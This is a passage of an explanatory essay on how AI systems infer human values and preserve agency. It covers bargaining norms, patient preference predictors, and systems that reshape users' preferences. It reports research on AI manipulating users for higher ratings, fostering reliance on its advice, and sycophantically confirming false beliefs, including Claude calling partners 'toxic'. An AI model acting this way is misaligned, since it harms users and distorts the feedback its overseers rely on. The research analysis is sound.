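Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Counting every answer equally favours the chatbot, but a contractualist might give the copyright holders a veto, out of respect for their claim to their own work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give practical reasons for relying on agreed norms. Companies have little incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially, but they can gain from shared rules that prevent conflict. A machine can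 also learn a limited set of norms more easily than everyone's preferences about everything. In the flat, the residents might agree that Ana gets her way one evening in three.

People may fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people *would* agree to, and that people could use separate systems when those systems hardly affect anyone else. For systems that could seriously harm others, they hope for at least minimal safety standards. But hypothetical agreement isn't consent, and designers would again have to infer people's values from evidence to predict it. Wang says that norms can also create hard choices. For example, an assistant required to be both honest and kind still has to decide what to tell someone who has written a bad novel.

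The greatest difficulty is to say what makes an agreement fair. The mathematician John Nash analysed bargains in which everyone gains compared with what they would get without a deal. His solution chooses the outcome with the highest product of those gains:

$$\prod_i (u_i-d_i)$$

Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility from the deal and *d*ᵢ is their utility without one. Suppose the landlord will turn off the heating unless the residents agree, and each resident finds having no heating exactly as bad as the temperature they like less. If they set the dial to 21 on a fraction *x* of evenings, Ana gains 3.89*x*, while Ben and Carl each gain 1.52(1 − *x*). The product is largest when *x* is one third, the same result as taking turns. The sizes of the gaps don't affect this result, because multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten. Nash's solution therefore works without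 a common scale.

It also gives more to people who have a better alternative to a deal. Suppose Ana can go to a friend's warm house, which is worth half as much to her as an evening in the flat at 21. Her gain from a deal is now 3.89(*x* − ½), and the product is largest when *x* is two thirds. Ana gets twice as many warm evenings because she needs the deal less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a stricter standard than mutual benefit, under which developers must justify an AI system's norms to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. Ben and Carl could probably reject a rule that favoured Ana because of her friend's house, but somebody still has to judge which rejections are reasonable.

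### What people call the best compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgments come closer to the sum or to Nash's product. They asked US adults to imagine that a local health department was choosing between three proposals, each of which would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. Depending on the version, the benefit was a cheaper appointment, a shorter wait, a shorter journey or a longer life. In one example, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit as follows:

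| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum and the third has the largest product. Participants chose the best compromise. Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw a chart showing the sum as area, a chart showing the product as volume, or both. Each condition produced 216 answers to cases where the two rules gave different results.

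| What participants saw | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |

The product easily beat the sum in every condition, even when the chart drew attention to the sum. The numbers-only result deserves less confidence, because those participants seem to have found the task difficult. When the two rules agreed on the best proposal, they picked it only 42% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Participants who saw charts picked it between 64% and 76% of the time. Moore and colleagues also compared the product with Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off and with a sum that included a penalty for inequality. People preferred the product's choice to that of Rawls's rule. They also preferred it to the penalised sum's choice at every size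 of penalty for which the two disagreed.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have contractualist intuitions. The results don't quite establish this, partly because participants had to pick the best "compromise", a word that already suggests an agreement. Someone could think the third proposal was the best compromise and still believe the second would do the most good.

There is also a utilitarian explanation, as there was for Layard and Oparina's survey. The first few dollars someone saves may improve their life more than the next few. If welfare rises with the logarithm of the amount saved, adding up welfare ranks the proposals in the same order as multiplying the dollar amounts, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

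The two rules often give the same result. When Moore and colleagues applied both to existing datasets, the results differed in 0.7% of the Moral Machine's dilemmas and in 15% of a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to lie to protect a friend.

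## What does predicting patients' treatment wishes show?

When a patient can no longer consent to treatment, doctors sometimes have to act on what the patient would agree to. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Medical staff restarted it, but lack of oxygen had badly damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband disagreed with her parents about whether she would want the tube.

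In many countries the rule for such cases is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides it into a question of fact (what would the patient decide now, if she could?) and a moral claim (that this is the right decision). The main alternative is to choose what is best for her welfare. Medicine is a useful test case because substituted judgment already allows one person to act on an inference about another's wishes, and researchers have measured how accurate those inferences are.

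### How often relatives are right

A surrogate is the person, usually a close relative, who decides for a patient. To test surrogates, researchers ask people which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, the person has been in a coma for months after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine and is unlikely to wake. The person and the surrogate each say whether the person would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

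A systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), combined 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes about 68% of the time. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the same reviewers, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), report that surrogates were no more accurate if the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

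People may mispredict their partners' wishes partly because they assume their partners are like them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to decide much as they would. This is reasonable for couples who agree about most things, but it leads to wrong predictions where they differ.

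Surrogates predict patients' wishes better than a coin toss would, so Earp and colleagues are too harsh in saying that surrogates' accuracy hovers around chance, if chance means 50%. A tougher comparison is to guess that every patient wants what most people want. In one US survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Predicting that everyone would refuse would be right three times in four, without using any information about the individual patient.

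### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues turned this idea into a single rule for all patients. If a patient has at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, the rule predicts that they want life-saving treatment. Otherwise, it predicts that they don't. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4%. The surrogates probably did better than 68% because these scenarios were easier.

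In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that it would start with large surveys, in which people say what treatment they would want in various situations and give their age, religion, education, attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with given characteristics is to want a particular treatment. For S, it might estimate that most young women of her background would refuse the tube.

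The overall accuracy of such a model doesn't show whose wishes it gets wrong. If it predicts that everyone in a permanent coma would refuse life support, it is right about the 75% who would and wrong about everyone who wouldn't. Including religion and other characteristics should reduce these errors, but the remaining ones will still be about people who disagree with most others like them.

A probability also has to be turned into a decision. Let *p* be the probability that S wants the tube, and suppose that wrongly removing it would be *k* times as bad for her as wrongly keeping it. The expected loss is *pk* if doctors remove the tube and 1 − *p* if they keep it, so they should keep it when

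$$p>\frac{1}{1+k}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If *k* is 9, doctors should keep the tube whenever there is more than a 10% chance that she wants it. But *k* depends on S too. Some people are most afraid of dying too soon, and others of spending years unconscious in a hospital bed. A designer who sets one threshold for all patients decides for them which mistake is worse.

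### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor called P4, a language model further trained on text by or about one patient. The text could include her emails, social media posts, health records and recorded conversations with doctors. While she was well, she could also answer questions about treatment or play games that make her trade one value against another. If she had done none of this, her family and friends could answer questions about her.

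The model would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want the decision made (for instance, how much say her family should have), how certain she would be, and how strongly she would feel. In principle, it could therefore help estimate *k*. It might also predict that S would want the tube even though most women like her would not.

The model would not make the decision, at least at first. Where the law lets relatives decide, they would choose what role the prediction should play. Ideally, people would say in advance whether they wanted a P4, which data it could use and how much weight its prediction should have relative to their family's opinion.

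### What the tests have found

By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished testing their own P4, but other researchers had tested related systems. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added information about personal preferences. The models were up to 70.6% accurate, and all three were more accurate than the participants' own partners. This comparison is better evidence than one with the 68% from older studies, because the models and the partners predicted the wishes of the same people.

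But patients' wishes may rest on mistakes. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that older Swiss adults who overestimated the chance of surviving CPR were more likely to want it. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would reproduce the error, much as a controller that learns from Ana's choices reproduces her false belief about her mattress.

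Results for language models are mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 artificial patients from the real choices of people who had had cancer. Each patient chose between pairs of treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In another experiment, it scored 53% after five examples and 64% after ten, then improved little. A follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), notes that the results of about 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences, so they did not show whether the model could detect what was distinctive about one person.

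*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that language models can learn a patient's wishes from a few examples. It showed models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and the models became little or no better at predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy, so the examples contained enough information for better predictions. However, these decisions were about strangers rather than the person's own care, and newer language models may do better.

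*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure. Fifteen people told a system based on GPT-4o about their daily lives, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each scenario, they first decided whether they would want CPR, then saw the system's recommendation and reasons. They said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

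In nine of those 65 cases, though, the participant had first chosen the opposite, so the system matched people's first choices in only 56 cases, or 74.7%. Those nine participants may have learned something from the system's reasons, or may just have gone along with a confident answer. The 74.7% figure is the relevant one for a patient like S, who can't be persuaded of anything.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) are encouraged by another experiment, in which language models simulated 1,052 people after reading long interviews with them. They suggest that about 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% in that experiment was the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their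 answers, for example, the simulations would have matched only 68%, the same as surrogates in the 2006 review.

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants now, so they test predictions against what people say they would want in hypothetical illnesses. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model that correctly predicted everything S said last year could therefore be wrong about what she would say today.

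### Must the reasons be the patient's own?

The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that predicting a patient's choice accurately isn't enough to respect her autonomy. Suppose 90% of women like S would refuse the tube. That is good evidence that S would refuse, but she would never have refused because of it. She might have thought about her faith or what her life would be like. In the strictest version of this view, people who decide for S should use only the reasons and evidence that she would have used.

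Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to understand a patient's reasons. If S's husband correctly remembers her saying that she would refuse, he respects her by acting on it, even if she never told him why. This is a good reply, but it does less to defend predictions from demographic data, because her husband is relying on something S said, while the surveys may contain nothing from her. The P4 is meant to add evidence from the patient herself.

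*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues against using a model trained on a patient's writing to predict her treatment wishes. If a patient once wrote to a friend about feeding tubes, her family should read the message itself. They could see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, whereas training mixes it in with everything else she wrote. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training data, and her family will get a statistical guess about people in general that looks like her own opinion. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the patient's records and show the family her exact words, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

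This is convincing when one clear statement settles the matter. It is less convincing when the evidence is hundreds of small remarks about independence, pain and family, none of which mentions treatment. A search could easily miss them, but a model might learn something from them together, especially if people's values are as closely connected as de Font-Reaulx believes. The family would find such an inference hard to check, though. Earp and colleagues hope that a P4 could cite its evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father after a stroke. The family could read that email, but they couldn't be sure the prediction was based on it.

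People may also care how others work out what they want. The philosopher Jakob Mainz points out that someone might hate the idea of a machine inferring her wishes from her demographic group or social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the use of a predictor. That protects anyone who makes her refusal known in time, but predictors are mainly for people who left no instructions, many of whom will have said nothing about predictors either. Earp and colleagues take no position on whether doctors should ever use a P4 without consent.

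### The family's role and the patient's earlier word

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes a move from "relational empathy to probabilistic inference" as the basis for these decisions. Critics of the P4 worry that families will find it hard to resist a definite answer from a machine, and that relatives who disagree will feel they have to prove their case. Earp and colleagues answer that the prediction should be only one piece of evidence, that human surrogates should remain responsible, and that families could choose not to see it. They add that a disagreement might help relatives notice that they are following their own wishes rather than the patient's. That could be useful, but it could also be painful, for example for a husband who feels he has to defend his memory of his wife against the prediction.

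Deciding alone can also distress surrogates. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* reports a review of 40 studies in which at least a third of surrogates suffered effects such as stress, guilt and doubt. The most common source of relief was knowing which treatment fitted the patient's preferences.

Surrogates and patients may want different things from a predictor. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, while the other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Surrogates commonly thought that they should determine how decisions are made, whatever the patient would have preferred, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Patients seem less attached to their family's role. Earp and colleagues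 cite a finding that only 21.8% still gave priority to involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest asking people in advance whether they would rather rely on a surrogate or a prediction.

A prediction could also override what the patient said earlier. Earp and colleagues intend the P4 for cases where her instructions are missing or don't cover the situation, but they point out that instructions can be many years old, while a model can use data from recent weeks. Suppose S had refused tube feeding in writing at 20, and a model trained on her later emails gave a 70% chance that she would now accept it. She wrote the refusal to settle the matter, and the prediction is only a guess that she would have changed her mind. If a guess could override her document, writing it would give her little control. It would be better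 to use the model as other researchers have proposed, to draft such instructions while the person is well, so that she can correct and approve them.

### Patients who can still speak

The case for predicting S's wishes depends on her being unable to state them. When adults can decide for themselves, the usual rule in medicine is to ask them and be guided by the answer. A doctor whose model was right 95% of the time would still have to ask, and would have to go by the patient's answer if it differed from the prediction. Her answer is better evidence of what she wants, and it is also a decision she has the authority to make, even if it's a mistake.

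Earp and colleagues' account of substituted judgment shows why forgetting this would be dangerous. They want the P4 to follow a patient's deeper values rather than predict every choice she would actually have made. If a patient had always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles, they would not withhold injected drugs for that reason once she had lost capacity. That seems right. But if a patient is awake and able to decide, a doctor may reassure her or argue with her, but may not inject her against her will on the grounds that her deeper values favour it. A controller that applied the same reasoning to Ana could lock the dial at 18 on the grounds that, deep down, she cares more about sleep than warmth. Substituted judgment does not permit this, because Ana is there to be asked.

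The permission also covers some people who are only briefly unreachable. If Ana is on a flight and the controller has to choose a temperature before she lands, it can reasonably act on its best prediction, because little is at stake and she can change the setting when she gets home.

The lessons about testing apply to other systems meant to predict what their users want. Such a system should be more accurate than guessing that everyone wants what most people want. Its designers should also compare its predictions with choices that people made before seeing those predictions.

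Patients who can speak for themselves may still want a prediction to consider. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project now describes its system as a "patient co-pilot". It suggests treatments, shows which of the patient's values support each one and points out where those values conflict. The patient still decides, but the nine reversals in Sim and colleagues' workshops suggest that such a system may change the preferences it is meant to learn.

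## What happens when a system changes the people it learns from?

Suppose the controller keeps the flat at 21 degrees on every shared evening for a whole winter. Ben gets used to the warmth, and by spring he picks 18 on 60 of 100 solo evenings, down from 82. His estimated gap in favour of 18 falls from 1.52 to 0.41. If Carl changes in the same way, the sum favours 21 degrees by 3.08 instead of 0.85. The controller's choice of 21 degrees helped to produce the new record that now seems to support it.

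This is a feedback loop in which the system acts on what it infers people value, its actions change how they choose, and it learns from the changed choices. Ben may have come to like the warmth, or he may have stopped bothering with the dial. Either way, his later choices are not independent evidence that the warm winter was good for him. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

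Parents, teachers and advertisers change people's preferences too. A system whose score depends on how satisfied people are poses a particular danger because it can raise that score by changing the people.

### When changing someone pays

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. The usual model of an AI system gives the person one fixed reward function. Theirs adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers everything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as their beliefs, moods and preferences. If *s* is the state of the world and *a* is the system's action, then the probability of what happens next is

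$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

So an action can change the person as well as the world. Because the reward function also depends on θ, the same person can judge the same event differently before and after the change.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. Over *n* rounds, converting Bob scores

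$$-100+100(n-1)=100(n-2)$$

This is positive from the third round on and reaches 800 after ten rounds. If a system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each round, and plans at least three rounds ahead, it will therefore convert him, even if nobody gave it the aim of spreading conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Any loss from making the change happens once, while the gain recurs in every later round. People with simple, predictable wants are easy to satisfy round after round, so a system that can influence wants has an incentive to simplify them.

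Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. A system that looks only one step ahead may recommend clickbait, because it counts the click and ignores the disappointment that follows. A system that looks further ahead would count the user's loss of trust against the clickbait, but it would also have time to benefit from converting Bob.

The calculation also assumes that Bob's ratings before and after the change are on the same scale. This is the same problem as comparing Ana with Ben, but within one person. If the believer's +100 were worth only 10 on the original Bob's scale, converting him would take twelve rounds to produce a net gain instead of three, but a system with a long enough horizon would still convert him.

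### Which self should count?

A designer could give the system a rule for which version of Bob to listen to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a serious flaw in each.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays after a few rounds |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays at once, because only the believer's rating counts |
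| The person at the start | The system holds people to views they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them develop better preferences than that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the only permitted plan is to do nothing |
| The present person, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
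| One version chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may end up worse off than if the system did nothing | Often the only permitted plan is to do nothing |

A system that follows a person's original preferences has no incentive to make them easier to please, but it can still lead to a change that the person regrets. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

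Under the last rule in the table, a tutor could teach a child to read if the child would approve both before and after learning. The rule allows no change when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. Bob objects to seeing conspiracy theories, and once he believed them he would object to not seeing them, so the system can only leave him alone. That is good for Bob, but the same rule would stop a therapist from helping a patient who would at first rather not change.

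Bob's ratings alone don't show whether it was legitimate to influence him. Suppose he hates practising the piano until he becomes good at it, and then loves it. His ratings could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would be glad that somebody had made him practise. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a designer has to make a moral judgment about which kinds of influence are legitimate. They acknowledge that their model leaves out people's own preferences about how they change, which could help. For example, Bob might welcome being talked into piano practice but resent being drawn into a conspiracy theory.

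Their analysis assumes that the designer already knows every version of the person and how each action would change them, so better inference would not by itself solve the problem. Real designers know much less. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of which version of the friend to serve.

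### Fewer options and higher scores

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that people could lose control of their lives to an AI that is truthful, seeks no power and tries only to do what they intend. The paper defines agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them.

Mitelut and colleagues start from the fact that such a system looks for recommendations people will accept, which are not always the best ones for them. People are also poor at noticing when they lose control. Mitelut and colleagues cite research in psychology and neuroscience suggesting that people can feel in control of an outcome when they are not, so users will not reliably mark a system down for narrowing their options. Finally, people with complicated goals are harder to please, so the system does better as people's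 goals become simpler. The researchers call this a result of the design rather than a malfunction, and want the objective to include a separate term for agency.

The last step needs more support. A system benefits from simplifying people only if it can influence their goals and its training rewards it for what happens afterwards. Carroll and colleagues' theorem gives a condition under which this would happen, but whether a given product meets that condition is an empirical question.

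Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with simulations. In the first, a simulated person chooses at random between four options, 10,000 times. One option always gives a reward of 1. The others give rewards of 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/10 and 1/100, so all four are worth the same on average. An AI watches and, after each choice, moves its estimate of that option's value a tenth of the way towards the reward. A reward of 100 raises the estimate to about 10, and it then takes about 22 tries without a reward for the estimate to fall below 1. Luck therefore keeps changing which option has the highest estimate. Averaged over ten runs, the AI favoured the four options 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although the person had no preference.

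The AI in that simulation could not affect the person. The next simulation had no AI, but random outside influences pushed the value of each option up and down. After 10,000 steps, the person was still choosing all four options about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most, and raised that option's value. Each increase was 1/200 as strong as the random influence. By the end, the person was choosing one option almost every time.

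A rough calculation helps explain how such a weak influence could matter. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 pushes of about 1 each typically move an option's value by about 100. The nudges mostly favour whichever option is already ahead, so 10,000 nudges of 1/200 add up to about 50.

The person also received much more total reward with the AI than without it. If utility is that reward, the AI did its job well. Anyone who thinks the person lost something has to either value the lost options for their own sake or deny that reward still measures the person's good once the AI has changed what they value.

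In one variation, the AI knew only the person's original values and never updated them, and the narrowing was weaker but still happened. In another, the AI had a hard limit on how far it could shift the value of an option, and the person kept using a range of options, which Mitelut and colleagues call a trivial result.

The simulations are too simple to support much of the argument. The learners are elementary, and the researchers programmed the AI to nudge people and chose how strongly. The simulations show how a small influence can accumulate. They don't show that real systems will seek such influence, because the AI didn't discover that narrowing someone's options would improve its score. Using fewer options isn't always a loss of agency either, since someone who tries four breakfasts and settles on porridge is still free to have toast.

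### Learning to stop checking

People can also lose control while their goals stay the same. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

In Oberman's model, ε is the share of the time that a person does what the adviser recommends. It changes from one round to the next by

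$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which the model assumes is higher when the user relies on it more, because such users question its answers less. In each round the adviser can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance.

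Suppose an answer that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 in the round it is given and closes 1% of the remaining distance to complete reliance, and that reliance does not fade. If the user starts with no reliance, one such answer in the first round adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The adviser counts each round's approval 5% less than the one before. Over a 15-round session, the later gains total 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 lost, so the best strategy is to answer helpfully throughout. Over 16 rounds they total 0.102, so the adviser does better by starting with an answer that builds reliance. With no limit on the number of rounds, the adviser keeps building reliance until the user follows at least 47% of its advice, or 90% if it discounts each later round by only 1%.

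The model shows that the same reward can produce a harmless adviser in short sessions and a manipulative one in long relationships. The exact thresholds mean little because Oberman chose the numbers for illustration. The model also leaves out people who use advice to improve their own plans, which is one of the main reasons to seek it.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The best evidence from real use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are false, or if their judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so they mostly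 rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

| Kind | Example of a moderate rating | Example of a severe rating |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgments | The user asks Claude whether they are a good person | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

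One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard, because rating every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human rating was "severe".

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, about 5% of those about society and culture, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

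In the most common pattern of distorted beliefs, users looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on it. In conversations about relationships, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and wrote messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Some came back to say they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

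Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise came soon after Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

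In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, partly because the researchers identified those cases by expressions of regret. People seem to rate harmful conversations highly unless they notice the harm. A company that trained its assistant on these ratings could complete the feedback loop by teaching it to do more of what misled people.

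Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's own reward models would have this effect. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. The reward model didn't push training towards disempowerment, as the raw ratings might have done, but it did little to prevent it.

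The high ratings don't prove that people were making a mistake. Sharma and colleagues caution that the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Deferring can be reasonable; a patient who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, may be acting on her own values. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they can't show whether users would have liked a more cautious answer less. Because the researchers studied each conversation separately, they could not observe whether anyone's values or reliance changed over time.

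### Scoring assistants on agency

Researchers can also test assistants directly. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) wrote tests for six behaviours they consider supportive of agency. They used a language model to generate thousands of messages from imaginary users and kept a varied set of 500 for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 scored the assistants' replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting some for each fault. For example, when a student asks for guidance without the answer, a reply loses 7 points for giving the answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions.

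| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for a crucial detail that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even when it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who wants the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
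| Encouraging learning | Helping a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to become, say, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. They averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. Several of the latest models across companies asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones, but Anthropic's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4.

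Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximise. One problem is that a user who asks an assistant to make a decision for her has already made a choice, and an assistant that refuses is overruling that choice for her own good. Another is that people disagree about what counts as support. When 468 people rated a sample of replies, o3's scores agreed moderately well with their average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), but individual raters agreed much less with the average of the others (0.32).

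Most of these models are now out of date. The newer *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), tested ten frontier models in six-turn conversations, since some harms build up gradually. It covers many effects on people besides agency, from learning to physical safety. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. But another language model played the user, so the benchmark measures what assistants say and can't detect a lasting change in a person.

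Experiments that follow real people are rarer. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use. Participants in one trial readily followed the AI's personal advice, but neither trial found a clear long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being.

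## Can respect for agency be built into the objective?

People can approve of an assistant even as they lose some control over their own lives, so some researchers want a system's objective, or the rules around it, to protect agency directly. They have proposed four main approaches, each of which gives the controller in the flat a different reason to leave Ana's dial alone.

| Approach | Why the controller leaves the dial alone | When it would take over |
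|---|---|---|
| Deference under uncertainty | Ana knows what she prefers and it doesn't | It becomes confident, or expects her to make mistakes |
| A separate term for agency | Taking away her goals lowers its score | The gain elsewhere is large enough |
| Human power as the whole objective | Its score is people's ability to reach their goals | Taking over would leave people more able to reach goals later |
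| Written rights and principles | A rule forbids it | The rule conflicts with another, or training hasn't made the system follow it |

### Deference under uncertainty

Suppose Ana goes to bed with the dial at 21, and the controller could turn it down to 18 for the night. The change is worth 4 to her if she cares more about sleep than warmth, and −5 if she cares more about warmth. Leaving the dial alone is worth 0. The controller estimates a 60% chance that she cares more about sleep.

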